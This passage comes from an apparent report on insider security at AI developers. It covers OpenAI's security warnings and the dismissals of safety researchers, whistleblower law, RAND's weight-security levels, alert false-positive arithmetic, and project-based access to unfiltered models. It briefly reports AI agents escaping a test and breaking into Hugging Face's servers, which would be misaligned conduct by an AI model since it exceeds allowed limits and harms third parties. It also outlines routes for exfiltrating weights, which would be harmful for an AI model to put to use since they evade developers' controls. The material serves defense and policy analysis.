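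The two accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI can protect its weights very well and still let thousands of people read about projects they have no part in. The reply doesn't establish how long access stayed broad after the first complaints, or what managers did about those complaints. The five sources are anonymous and some may have grievances, but they describe one specific shared repository, and OpenAI confirms that it exists.

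A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work and lets one person fix a fault everywhere it appears. Splitting the code up slows people down, and a company may lose more by falling behind its competitors than it would from theft. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". That is a former employee's reading of their motives, but it fits what the five sources said about management.

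In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. If this is right, the effort began at least a month before OpenAI found the recorder, so the recorder can't have prompted it. A reassignment this large also suggests that managers thought a lot of work remained, almost four years after the earliest warnings, because a company with a well-funded security program seldom needs to move so many engineers at once. The number of engineers is a poor measure of success, though. OpenAI would learn more by counting how many people can read each sensitive project before and after the change.

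The warnings concerned the habit of letting staff find out about work they had no part in, and the alleged questions about rooms and ministers relied on that habit. But the warnings did not predict a microphone behind a television, and a better-divided repository would not have stopped one. Prosecutors have little reason to examine the warnings, since OpenAI is the victim, but its board could ask for each complaint, the date it reached senior leaders, the reply, and any request for security staff or money that managers refused. TD Bank's managers also had reasons for postponing each improvement, and the pattern became obvious only when investigators put the decisions in order.

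## OpenAI: secrecy rules, dismissals and the right to raise concerns

The people who told Reuters about years of security warnings at OpenAI may have broken its confidentiality rules. Employees can seldom report a weakness without describing it, and the description is often confidential. An AI developer needs a rule against leaks, or it would struggle to discipline someone like Google's Linwei Ding. But if the rule doesn't make clear which reports it allows, cautious employees may report nothing, and the company won't hear about misuse that its software misses.

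### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the amount he risked at nearly $2 million.

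Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

The promise not to criticise OpenAI did little to protect secrets, because staff had separate confidentiality obligations. It mainly restricted people who wanted to criticise the company without revealing secrets, such as a former engineer who thought it neglected security.

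In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation, including in public if other routes failed. They accepted that staff should first use an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, if an adequate one existed.

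OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, a group of US senators asked who received reports made through the company's reporting channels. This matters because a hotline gives little protection if its messages go to the manager the caller is criticising.

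In a July complaint, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024)). The Washington Post reported their claim that staff had needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that the company had already removed the terms barring criticism. There appears to be no public record of how the complaint ended.

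### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). He had earlier written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets, and had sent it to members of the board after a major security incident.

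According to *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for this. He also said OpenAI told him at his dismissal that the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he described the alleged leak as a document about future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He thought he had removed everything sensitive, but OpenAI objected to a line about when it expected to build human-level AI.

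OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. She also said the company disagreed with many of his claims, including those about its security.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI give conflicting accounts of the memo, but he doesn't deny sending the document to outsiders. If his account of the warning is right, OpenAI punished him for telling directors about a risk they were supposed to oversee. That would be a serious fault in a compliance program even if his later dismissal was justified.

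### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff in the autumn of 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information.

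The three dismissed researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. The next day OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly identify the information or the policies.

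The former employees deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site. They also deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, the evaluation organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. The table lists what each of them said, mostly as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and what evidence might help settle the dispute.

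| Employee | Account of the dismissal | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR; he says talking to METR was his job | The written limits on what he could share with METR, and his messages |
| Wang, program manager | OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email; she says she got the access for recruiting and later asked IT to remove it | Her request to IT, and the dates on which she opened the mailbox |
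| Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests; the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material | The shared documents, and any approval to share them |

If Wang's account is right, OpenAI left her with a permission that she no longer needed and had asked it to remove. That would be a fault in its access controls, but it would not show whether she had a work reason each time she opened the mailbox. OpenAI could probably determine that from its logs.

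The dispute over METR is harder to resolve from outside. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says his managers did make that link. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI had several reasons and told him only one. His appointment as METR's contact gave him permission to discuss the incident, but not necessarily to share everything he knew.

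### Signal chats and a letter from Congress

A different explanation emerged later in October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three had set the messages to disappear, and they say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

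Once disappearing messages are deleted, OpenAI can't read them and the researchers can't produce them to show that they were harmless. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, so using it doesn't prove a leak. A company can still forbid it for work conversations, and US prosecutors ask what companies allow. OpenAI would need to show that its rule was clear before the chats took place and that it applied the rule to executives too.

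It is also unclear whether the three agreed to the phone checks. An employee's phone may hold messages to a lawyer or a regulator, so a company that searches phones for leaks could discover which employees have reported the company. An outside lawyer could do the search, look only for the suspected leak and keep everything else from the company.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

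The same letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, the warning reached people who had the power to act on it but also wanted to keep to the launch schedule.

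### Who the law protects

US whistleblower protections are spread across separate laws. Most protect people who report lawbreaking, and protection usually depends on whom they tell. The table covers the main rules that could apply to staff at a Californian AI developer, along with one federal bill.

| Rule | Who it covers | Protected recipients | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, at a public or private company | SEC staff | A possible breach of securities law |
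| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Government agencies, supervisors, and colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | A suspected breach of law |
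| Federal trade secrets law | Employees and contractors | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | A suspected breach of law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Staff who work on AI | Government bodies, Congress and supervisors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger |

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can break the rule even if it stops nobody from reporting. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that said witnesses could be disciplined for discussing internal investigations without approval from the company's lawyers. The SEC knew of no case in which the form had stopped anyone from contacting it. In 2023 the SEC applied the rule to Monolith Resources,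 a privately held company, so a developer can't avoid the rule by staying private.

The rule concerns obstruction. A separate part of the same law protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, not those who have told only a manager.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. They may not use a policy or contract to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, or punish those who make them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not protect contractors or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents.

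Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

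SB 53 would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI, but it might protect a warning to his supervisor about the same facts. It isn't publicly known whether any of the three made a protected disclosure before OpenAI dismissed them.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues prefer its "substantial and specific" danger standard to California's threshold because employees could report a serious danger without predicting 50 casualties. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation claims into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower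 provisions. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

### The same fault disclosed to three people

In a hypothetical case, a security engineer in California discovers that a large AI developer has switched off its alerts for copying of model weights because they were slowing down a training run. The company promised in its published safety framework to keep the alerts on at all times. The engineer complains to a manager, who does nothing.

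The engineer first writes to California's attorney general. SB 53 probably protects this if the engineer's job includes managing the risk of stolen weights. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a broken security promise could be a violation even if the engineer can't show that 50 people might die. California's general whistleblower law should also help. A letter to the SEC about the alerts would fall under Rule 21F-17 only if it concerned a possible securities violation, such as falsely telling investors that the alerts were running. In either case, the engineer should describe the fault without attaching large numbers of internal files, because the immunity in trade secrets law covers only disclosures made in confidence to report a suspected violation.

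Now suppose the engineer tells a company-approved outside evaluator about the problem. None of the laws in the table protects disclosures to a private evaluator, and the federal bill would not change that, so the engineer depends on the company's permission. If the evaluator's contract covers security controls and names the engineer as a contact, the disclosure is ordinary work. If the contract covers only tests of the model, the company could call the disclosure a leak, even though the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement and may be the outsider best able to judge the problem.

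The engineer takes the greatest risk by telling a journalist. The laws in the table don't protect the engineer for giving confidential details to the press, and the constitutional right to free speech doesn't restrain private employers, only the government. The company could dismiss the engineer and sue, even if the story was accurate and led the company to switch the alerts back on. The engineer could probably say publicly that the company takes security too lightly, but few readers would have reason to believe it without details.

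### How strict secrecy should be

OpenAI has good reasons for strict rules. It can't recover a research secret once a competitor has read it, and a detailed warning about weak monitoring may show an attacker how to evade it. Employees also misjudge what is sensitive, as Aschenbrenner may have done by not removing the line about OpenAI's expectations. A spy can pose as a concerned researcher or recruit one, so a company can't exempt everyone who says they acted for safety. OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its meeting room a day before the three dismissals became public. No public evidence links the recorder to the dismissals, but it shows why managers might worry about leaks.

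OpenAI may also have kept the details private to protect the three people or other staff. It said it needed "a high degree of trust" to do its work, and praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which the researchers had feared it might abandon.

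Critics reply that a company can't be trusted to judge leaks that embarrass it. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence against self-regulation, although he helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral.

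The evidence that the dismissals silenced anyone is still thin. It comes mostly from the three former employees, who say current staff are afraid to speak. OpenAI could test this by comparing the number of internal reports before and after 1 October, and by having an outside firm survey staff anonymously about whether they would report a problem. A fall in reports wouldn't be conclusive, because some staff may have had nothing to report.

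The critics' complaint about vagueness is stronger. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same, so their safest choice is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. OpenAI could fix this without publishing anyone's messages by telling staff which rule the three broke and giving an invented example of a breach. Strict secrecy towards journalists is also easier to defend when staff can raise concerns elsewhere.

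### Channels that protect both secrets and warnings

A developer can punish leaks and still hear warnings if its rules and investigations have these features:

- A list of permitted recipients. It should state that staff may contact regulators without asking anyone, and it should name the approved evaluators, the subjects staff may discuss with them and the channel to use. Someone should answer borderline questions within a day, in writing, so that an employee who asked first can prove it.
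- Investigators who are independent of the managers criticised. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust. If an employee has criticised a manager, that manager should not decide whether the employee leaked. The investigators should report to a board committee.
- Written reasons. The employee should learn which rule the company thinks they broke, when, and what they shared with whom. They should be able to answer before the company decides, though it can suspend their access in the meantime.
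- Consistent discipline. The investigators should compare the case with earlier breaches, including those by executives who told reporters something flattering about the company. If only critical leaks lead to dismissal, the company is punishing criticism.
- Tracking of reports and of the people who make them. The board should know how long each report took to resolve, who resolved it, and what happened to the person's pay, promotion and employment over the next two years.

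The last feature addresses a problem that Sayidali and colleagues illustrate with another OpenAI case. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. It said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from the timing whether the dismissal was retaliation, because people who object to launches may also break unrelated rules.

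A comparison like the one proposed for callers to Wells Fargo's ethics line would help, but an AI developer has fewer reports to count. Suppose 30 people report concerns in a year, six of them leave within the next year, and the usual departure rate is 10%. The company would expect three to leave, and there is about a 7% probability that six or more would leave by chance alone. Six departures would not prove retaliation, but they would be concerning enough that a director should read the file on each one and speak to the person who left.

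## Technical controls on weights, models and internal tools

Colleagues can report misuse, but an insider may already have stolen the weights by the time anyone notices. Technical controls limit what an insider can do before then. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the best-known scheme for these controls, based on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

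### The level that should stop insiders

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
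| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the lowest level that covers insiders, and the insiders it covers have good access but few resources. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service could draw on the resources listed under SL4 or SL5. A company at SL3 might therefore stop an engineer acting alone but still lose its weights to an engineer working for such a service.

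The definitions were the same in 2026, but later work has added detail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the top level, which RAND had considered out of reach in 2024. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the contributors. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the original definitions, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

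### Fewer people and fewer copies

At SL3, RAND caps the number of people with each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 may run their own code on a model through an interface that limits output. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. Permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

Limiting how many people can access model weights leaves fewer potential thieves and fewer accounts for an outsider to steal, but some researchers then have to wait for a colleague with access. The experts disagreed sharply. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

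The cap achieves little if other copies exist, because a thief can take the least protected one. RAND therefore tells companies at SL2 to keep weights off laptops. At SL3, they should keep weights in a few centrally managed places, where researchers can't make another copy for an experiment.

Even people with access shouldn't be able to read the file freely. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but someone could run it again and again until they had them all. SL3 allows three ways of working:

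- Functions that security staff have reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns only text.
- The researcher's own code, in a closed environment that limits total output.
- Any code at all, on an isolated network in a room where nobody may carry electronic storage in or out.

RAND concedes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) fits none of the three because it gives full access to the weights. People who study whether models are safe would therefore be among those most inconvenienced.

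### How long a stolen file takes to leave

Limits on outbound data slow the theft of weights because the files are large. The number of days a thief needs is the file size divided by the daily limit. The table assumes a file of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes).

| What the thief takes | At 1 GB a day | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 days | 10 days |
| A compressed copy, a quarter of the size | 250 days | 2.5 days |
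| A tenth of the file's size | 100 days | 1 day |

A theft that takes 1,000 days rather than ten gives the company almost three years to notice, and the model may be out of date before the copy is complete.

The lower rows matter because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. If a model stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to four bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, and the rounded model still performs decently. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, a limit of 100 gigabytes a day leaves the company one day to react.

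RAND suggests giving perhaps 50 approved researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month each. One researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but all 50 accounts together could take it in two months. The company therefore has to monitor the total taken as well as each person's use, since an outsider might control many accounts.

At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, for example through a cable that can't carry more. A dishonest administrator can switch off a software limit but would have to enter the building to replace a cable. RAND suggests a yearly total of around 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte file, that is about 137 megabytes a day, so even a tenth of the file would take two years to copy out.

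How much a limit on outbound data disrupts legitimate work depends on what else has to leave by the same route. A gigabyte holds more than 150 million words of plain text, so a research team that reads a model's answers would hardly notice a limit of one gigabyte a day. But a chatbot service that sends 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million customers sends out about 600 gigabytes daily. This may explain why the experts argued so heatedly about the measure. Some believed it would do little harm to legitimate use, and others thought it both ineffective and very harmful.

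Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy one building and have a physical limit on outbound data. Data above that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, and they accept that this might make training across distant sites infeasible.

A data limit does nothing about a drive in someone's pocket. At SL4, RAND also bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights.

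### Two-person approval

RAND's SL3 requires two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example with a "force submit" button. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed an existing review process.

SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect. Without the wait, someone who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. At SL5, nobody works alone with the weights.

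Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing two-person approval with cryptography, by splitting a key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone. One of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also reproduce advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to rotate these duties so that two people have less chance to conspire.

Two-person approval can stop a lone thief, but it causes delays, especially when a system fails at night and only one authorised engineer is awake.

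### Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

A company can encrypt weights on a disk or a network fairly easily, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. At that moment, an administrator who controls the server might copy them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using a sealed area inside the processor that the rest of the server can't read.

RAND sets conditions for protecting weights inside a sealed area of a server's hardware. The sealed area must create the decryption key itself and never release it. It must run only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code may output only the model's answers. A company that met these conditions would no longer have to trust its server administrators with the weights, but it would still have to trust the people who sign the code.

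The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and didn't resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also depended on a sealed area in the server's main processor. Chip makers still didn't design against physical attacks, and current chips couldn't stop someone from combining several approved operations to extract data.

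AI developers can't fix these faults themselves. Chip makers need years to add a security feature, so a developer has to ask for it while the chip is still being designed. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

### Staff vetting

RAND recommends background checks for all staff at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for anyone who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. It also recommends training employees to report suspicious behaviour, citing a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of stealing data. That report found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

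Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting every job into five tiers, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. Staff in the third tier and above would also report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. Those in the fourth and fifth would also give notice of travel, and the company would interview them and their references. The company would rescreen staff in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest every 13. Both intervals are longer than RAND's interval of six months.

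Vetting can reveal a false CV, heavy debts or earlier misconduct. It is less useful against people who change after joining. Linwei Ding's first known upload came three years after Google hired him.

A private company also can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether SL5 needs government help. Government help would not guarantee that vetting catches every spy. RAND's list of spies includes Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

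### Fifty false alerts for four real ones

Even accurate monitoring software mostly flags honest people, because very few employees are thieves. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are stealing. If its software flags 80% of the thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag four thieves and about 50 honest employees.

- Real alerts: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- False alerts: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50
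- Share of alerts that are real: 4 ÷ 54 ≈ 7%

The software misses one thief and flags 12 or 13 innocent people for each guilty one. If it checks everyone monthly with the same error rate, it produces about 600 false alerts a year. Investigators may then start to accept any plausible explanation, as Société Générale's control staff did.

If only 100 people can access the weights and the company looks for weight theft only among them, the result depends on how many of the thieves are in that group.

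| Group monitored | Thieves in the group | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 100 with access, including every thief | 5 | 4 | 1 | 81% |
| 100 with access, thieves spread evenly across the company | 0.1 on average | 0.08 | 1 | 7% |

The middle row is a best case because it assumes that all five thieves are among the 100 people with access. If thieves are no more common in that group than elsewhere, there is only about a 10% chance that it contains any, and each alert is as unreliable as before. But each check produces only about one alert, so an investigator has time to examine it properly. The truth probably lies between these two cases, since a spy would try to join the group.

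To get only one false alert while monitoring all 5,000 staff, the company would need software that was 50 times less likely to flag an honest person. Limiting access to 100 people is much easier, but the thieves among the other 4,900 staff would remain, and they may still be able to take research secrets or read customers' conversations.

### Hired attackers

Companies can hire specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it, a practice called red-teaming. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with a large budget, the system's design and code, and an employee's login, so that it can act as an insider. At SL4, the company also tests the weights' isolation by placing software beside them that constantly tries to send itself out to the internet.

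Testers should attack each layer of defence separately. RAND requires two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each should hold even if all the others fail. If one layer fails a test, the company should treat the whole system as failed.

A security test can reveal a route to the weights, such as a forgotten copy, before a thief finds it, but the test does not stop theft by itself. The company pays a fee and also takes on a new risk, because the outside testers learn where its defences are weak. It therefore has to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

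Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, as the paper discloses. The ranking came from a wider group of experts, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop.

The company also needs people to act on what the testers find. At SL3, RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. A developer with 5,000 employees would need 250.

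### Research secrets

Most of these controls rely on the weights being a very large file in a known place. Under an outbound data limit of one gigabyte a day, an insider could send out a five-kilobyte note about a research secret in less than half a second.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's security levels to techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of advances could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

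These secrets are found in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, hiring former employees and drawing out details in friendly conversation. The experts they consulted judged that even amateurs could feasibly use several of these methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or what former employees know.

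The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments. A researcher who improves training data, for example, doesn't learn how another team makes its chips run faster. The divisions become stricter at each level:

- At SL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At SL3, the company names each compartment, lists its members, labels its documents and uses software to enforce the divisions. It also bans personal devices for research and restricts screenshots.
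- At SL4, encryption separates the compartments, and guards may screen people as they leave secure rooms. Staff must also take holidays, which Kerviel avoided, so that a stand-in can notice anything odd.
- At SL5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or works on them remotely. The company restricts travel and may provide living quarters on site.

Compartmentalizing access limits how much one person can take, and the same restrictions must apply to internal AI assistants. No control can remove what a person already knows, so when a researcher leaves for a competitor, the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements and the courts.

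Protecting research secrets disrupts work more than protecting weights because the restrictions affect ordinary conversation. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields, which the SL5 rules would prevent. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was necessary and burdensome, but disagreed about when it was justified. SL3 seems reasonable for a developer's most valuable techniques, while the SL5 restrictions look excessive for all but a few projects. A company can choose a lower level for research secrets than for weights.

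### Who may use an unfiltered model

Enclaves and data limits do not stop misuse through an authorised account, so the company also has to control who uses the model and what they ask it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safety filters, and whether every interaction is logged. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing any access tiers and the rules for employees.

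Approval by project would give each user a defined purpose:

1. The tester submits a request that names the test, the subject, the model version, the people involved and an end date.
2. Someone outside the team who understands the subject approves it.
3. The company opens accounts for that project only, which work only on company devices.
4. The system logs each prompt and answer under the tester's name, in a record the tester can't edit.
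5. Software compares the prompts with the approved project. A person follows up anything it flags, and reads a random sample of the rest.
6. Access ends on the agreed date, or earlier if the tester changes teams.

The automatic review should flag requests that don't match a tester's assigned work, such as a virology tester asking how to get into a hospital's network. A public chatbot's filter, which looks for dangerous questions, would flag almost everything testers write because their job is to ask such questions. RAND adds that monitoring should combine a user's activity across sessions, because someone can break a large request into many small ones.

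This review would miss a virology tester who collects answers about viruses for private use. The company could reduce that risk by running standard questions automatically and showing testers only the scores. It could also require two people for the most dangerous sessions.

Most staff don't need an unfiltered model. Delaney and colleagues ask whether internal models refuse clearly harmful requests even from authorised employees. A developer could keep refusals on by default and remove them only for approved projects, while keeping the logs on.

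The approvals might delay safety tests shortly before a launch, when testers have the least time. Same-day approval for routine tests would help. Reviewers also see the dangerous answers, so the company should keep the number of reviewers small and check their access too.

### Reported misuse of restricted models

There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 of staff or contractors misusing restricted models. The closest reported case is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor's credentials, with no reported attacks. No public report appears to describe an employee using an unfiltered model to cause harm. However, a company could keep such misuse quiet, as it could with weight theft.

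The Mythos case shows how a restriction can fail. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that the group used the contractor's access and guessed where the model was, drawing on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed the model's web address.

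A guessable address does not control access. If the reports are right, either the contractor's login worked for a model it should not have, or the system failed to check who was using it. Approving access by project would have tied the login to one evaluation, one model and one person's device. The group reportedly still had access about two weeks after the launch, so an alert for use outside an approved project might also have ended that access sooner.

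Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. His figure is a guess, but it shows why a developer should ask its partners for a list of named users.

### The objection from research speed

Many researchers would object that these controls slow their work while competitors carry on. RAND largely accepts that the higher security levels will slow work. At SL4, the security team can veto product decisions, and the company prioritizes preventing leaks over speed. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity and culture.

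Strict controls are much less of a burden if they cover only a few systems. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. Outside the enclaves, but still on an isolated network, researchers can try out code that hasn't passed full human review. Most employees don't need the weights, so capping access at 100 people should hardly affect them.

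Competition is a harder problem, because a company that adopts SL5 alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies start now on the parts that take longest, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This keeps the daily burden low for longer, but it works only if managers recognise the danger six months ahead. A spy could also copy the weights before the switch.

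For weights, the SL3 measures seem justified today because they mostly affect a small number of people and the company can't recover a stolen copy. The case for SL4 and SL5 depends on how dangerous the particular model is.

### Staff privacy

Effective monitoring can become intrusive. The SL4 measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reports on employees' relationships, reviews of their publications and rules on social media. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce recommends using personnel records, because workplace conflict and resentment precede some insider crimes. NIST warns that this raises significant privacy concerns and advises companies to involve lawyers.

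A company can make monitoring less intrusive by watching sensitive systems closely and people's private lives as little as possible. A log of who opened the weights contains little about anyone's marriage or health. The company can limit closer checks to people who accept a sensitive role, and tell them beforehand what information it will collect, who will see it and when it will be deleted.

Resentment is a particularly risky warning sign because an employee who keeps complaining about poor security may look disgruntled to a manager, and monitoring could become a way to punish critics. Investigators should open cases based on what someone did with files or access, and should never count a complaint against the person who made it.

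### Vetting by nationality

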